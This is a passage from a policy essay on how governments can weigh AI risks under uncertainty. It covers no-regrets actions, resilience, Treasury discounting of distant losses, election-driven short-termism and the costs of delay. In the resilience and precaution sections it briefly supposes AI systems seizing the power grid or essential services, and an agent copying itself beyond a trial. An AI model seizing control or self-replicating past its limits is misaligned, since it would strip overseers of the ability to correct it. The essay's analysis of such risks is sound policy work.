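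A plan with triggers can still miss a danger that nobody thought to measure. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by harm that is actual or "reasonably foreseeable". An unforeseeable danger falls outside that definition. The paper's first recommendation is therefore that governments have the capacity and money to act early and scale up quickly. An emergency team with money and legal powers is useful even in an emergency its founders did not expect.

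Some actions need no trigger because they make sense in almost any future. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 meeting in Washington where 46 leaders from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations looked for such actions. They mapped two very different AI futures and worked back to actions worth taking in 2026 in either case. At a meeting that FAS reported in January, with two members of Congress present, participants considered "no-regrets" actions to prepare for misuse and loss of control.

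The phrase "no regret" is usually an exaggeration. All three options in the invented table have some regret in at least one future, and staging has the least. A list of night-time phone numbers for engineers at AI companies comes close to having no regret, but a permanent reserve of trained staff does not, because the government has to pay them every year whether or not it needs them.

### Putting resilience ahead of prediction

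Most of these methods still require officials to describe the future in some detail. *A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* instead advises governments to rely less on predicting probabilities and impacts and more on strengthening society's resilience. They can do this by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and keeping the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves. Three researchers developed the guide with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) introduced it in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that gives their own views, not the organisation's.

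Cyberattacks show the appeal of precautions that don't depend on knowing the odds. Régis and colleagues point out that officials may know that AI can help with certain hacking tasks but be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become across an economy. A group of hospitals could still replace its oldest computers, separate its networks so that an attack on one hospital doesn't shut down the others, and practise giving out medicines from paper records.

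But resilience still requires some prediction. If the group has money to protect only three of its hospitals this year, it has to choose which three, based partly on where an attack seems likely or would do the most damage.

The more serious limit of resilience is that some harm is irreversible. RAND (2026) also proposes making resilience the central goal of AI policy, and defines it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. To recover, people need time, working institutions and enough control over events to repair the damage. If a criminal used AI to design a deadly virus, strong hospitals would save many patients but could not bring back the dead. If AI systems took lasting control of a country's essential services, people might never get the chance to apply what they had learned.

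The guide's first two aims still have some value in these cases. Cutting a system's connection to the power grid, for example, builds resilience and also prevents the system from seizing the grid. Preserving the capacity to adapt helps least, because it works only if people can still respond after the first failure. Governments therefore need separate measures for harm they could not repair, such as requiring evidence of safety before release, and have to accept that some of these measures will later look unnecessary.

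AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues against such intervention. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks that AI's risks are abnormal because even developers do not know what abilities will emerge, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. The essay concedes that misuse can come quickly, since an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. It still favours resilience, and expects that governments that neglect it will be forced into more onerous and less effective restrictions.

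They also explain why resilience is neglected. It requires ordinary policymaking to work better, but the American federal government is slow, and politicians find it easier to justify rules for a few AI companies than changes across society. This is convincing, but it weakens the case for relying on resilience alone. A country that has not replaced its hospitals' old computers cannot justify allowing the release of a dangerous model by citing resilience it does not have.

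### What discounting does to distant harm

Officials who accept that a distant danger is real may still find that it looks small in their calculations. Governments discount future costs and benefits, which means reducing them by a fixed percentage for each year of delay to get a present value. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which accompanies the February 2026 edition of the British government's appraisal manual, sets the rate at 3.5% a year above inflation for short-term proposals. The Treasury applies that rate for 30 years and lower ones afterwards, beginning with 3%. For a loss of £1 billion in 50 years, the sum is

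£1 billion ÷ (1.035^30 × 1.03^20) = £1 billion ÷ (2.807 × 1.806) ≈ £197 million

On these figures, a department could justify spending at most £197 million today to be certain of preventing the loss. If the loss had a 10% chance of happening, the limit would be just under £20 million.

The discount rate matters much less for short projects than for long ones. The research centre CETEx compared the costs and benefits of a policy that pays £100 a year for 15 years and costs £100 a year for five. Its benefits were 2.29 times its costs at a rate of 1.4%, 2.02 times at 3.5% and 1.85 times at 5%, so it looks worthwhile at all three. But £1 billion in 50 years is worth about £499 million today at 1.4% and £87 million at 5%.

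An independent review, HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), explains how the 3.5% discount rate is calculated. The rate is the sum of 0.5% because people prefer benefits sooner, 2% because the Treasury expects people to grow richer by about that much each year, and 1% for risk, including the risk that a catastrophe wipes out a project's benefits.

The last two parts are poorly suited to AI disasters. The growth term assumes that the victims will be richer than people are today, but a disaster could leave them poorer. The risk term lowers the value of future benefits because a catastrophe might destroy them, which makes little sense when the project is meant to prevent that catastrophe. Without these two parts, only the 0.5% remains, and the £1 billion counts as about £779 million. IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a comment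 by British actuaries on the review, highlights the related idea of "social insurance". Safeguards against an AI disaster resemble insurance because they provide benefits when the country is badly off and each pound does the most good.

HM Treasury tells officials to follow additional guidance where effects last more than 50 years and involve very large, practically irreversible transfers of wealth between generations. Discounting is a weaker reason for neglecting AI than for neglecting nuclear waste, because many of the harms that experts fear from AI could come soon. After discounting, a loss of £1 billion in ten years is still valued at £709 million.

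### Why elections favour waiting

A minister's planning horizon may be shorter than the Treasury's. Voters see the cost of safeguards before the next election, but the benefit may be a disaster avoided under a later government.

In the invented example, staging beats waiting by 6.4 to 5.2 at probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But a minister who expects any take-off to happen after they leave office might ignore the take-off column. Waiting then beats staging by 7.2 (6 + 1.2) to 6.9 (4.8 + 2.1), so the minister could make the wrong choice for the country while accepting every number in the table.

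Public opinion does not obviously support waiting. Wiblin, who wants stricter rules, reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and only 2% think AI is advancing too slowly. But he ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the issues behind the voter backlash in the congressional elections of November 2026. People who tell pollsters they support rules may still vote based on other issues, such as food prices.

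Institutions can also block a popular measure. An AI bill would need 60 votes in the US Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. A legislature that does agree could write triggers and funding into law. A later government could still cancel them, but it would have to vote publicly to do so, which would make neglect more visible.

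### What precaution gives up

Critics of precaution object that delay also leads to deaths and financial losses, although the people harmed are harder to identify. Driverless cars are the clearest example in robotics. Urbanism Next's *The Enemy of Good* summarises a study of what happens if governments wait for nearly perfect vehicles. The sooner the vehicles go into use, the more lives they save, and large safety improvements may be hard to achieve before they are on the road. A regulator who holds back a car that is already somewhat safer than human drivers therefore allows crashes that the car would have prevented.

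The sums could be much larger for AI as a whole. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) compared economies in which AI assists people with economies in which AI agents work autonomously. He estimated that a country that gave up autonomous agents until 2045 would need other benefits, such as greater safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times its current annual output to make up for the lost growth.

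That cost is high, but it could be justified. If loss of control would cost the equivalent of 50 years of output (an invented figure), giving up agents would break even if it lowered the chance of losing control by 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would, so the government still has to decide without knowing the probabilities. Few governments face an all-or-nothing choice, however. They can, for example, allow agents to do medical research but keep them away from power grid controls.

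The objection is strongest where failures are small and people can learn from them. If a health ministry waited for a lifting robot that never dropped anyone, care-home residents would keep waiting to get out of bed and staff would keep injuring their backs. The ministry could instead try the robot in five homes, with a carer beside it, and expand the trial if the results were good. This works because a fall in one home does not cause falls in the others. An AI agent that can copy itself to other computers could spread beyond its trial, so even a small trial is safe only if the agent stays isolated.
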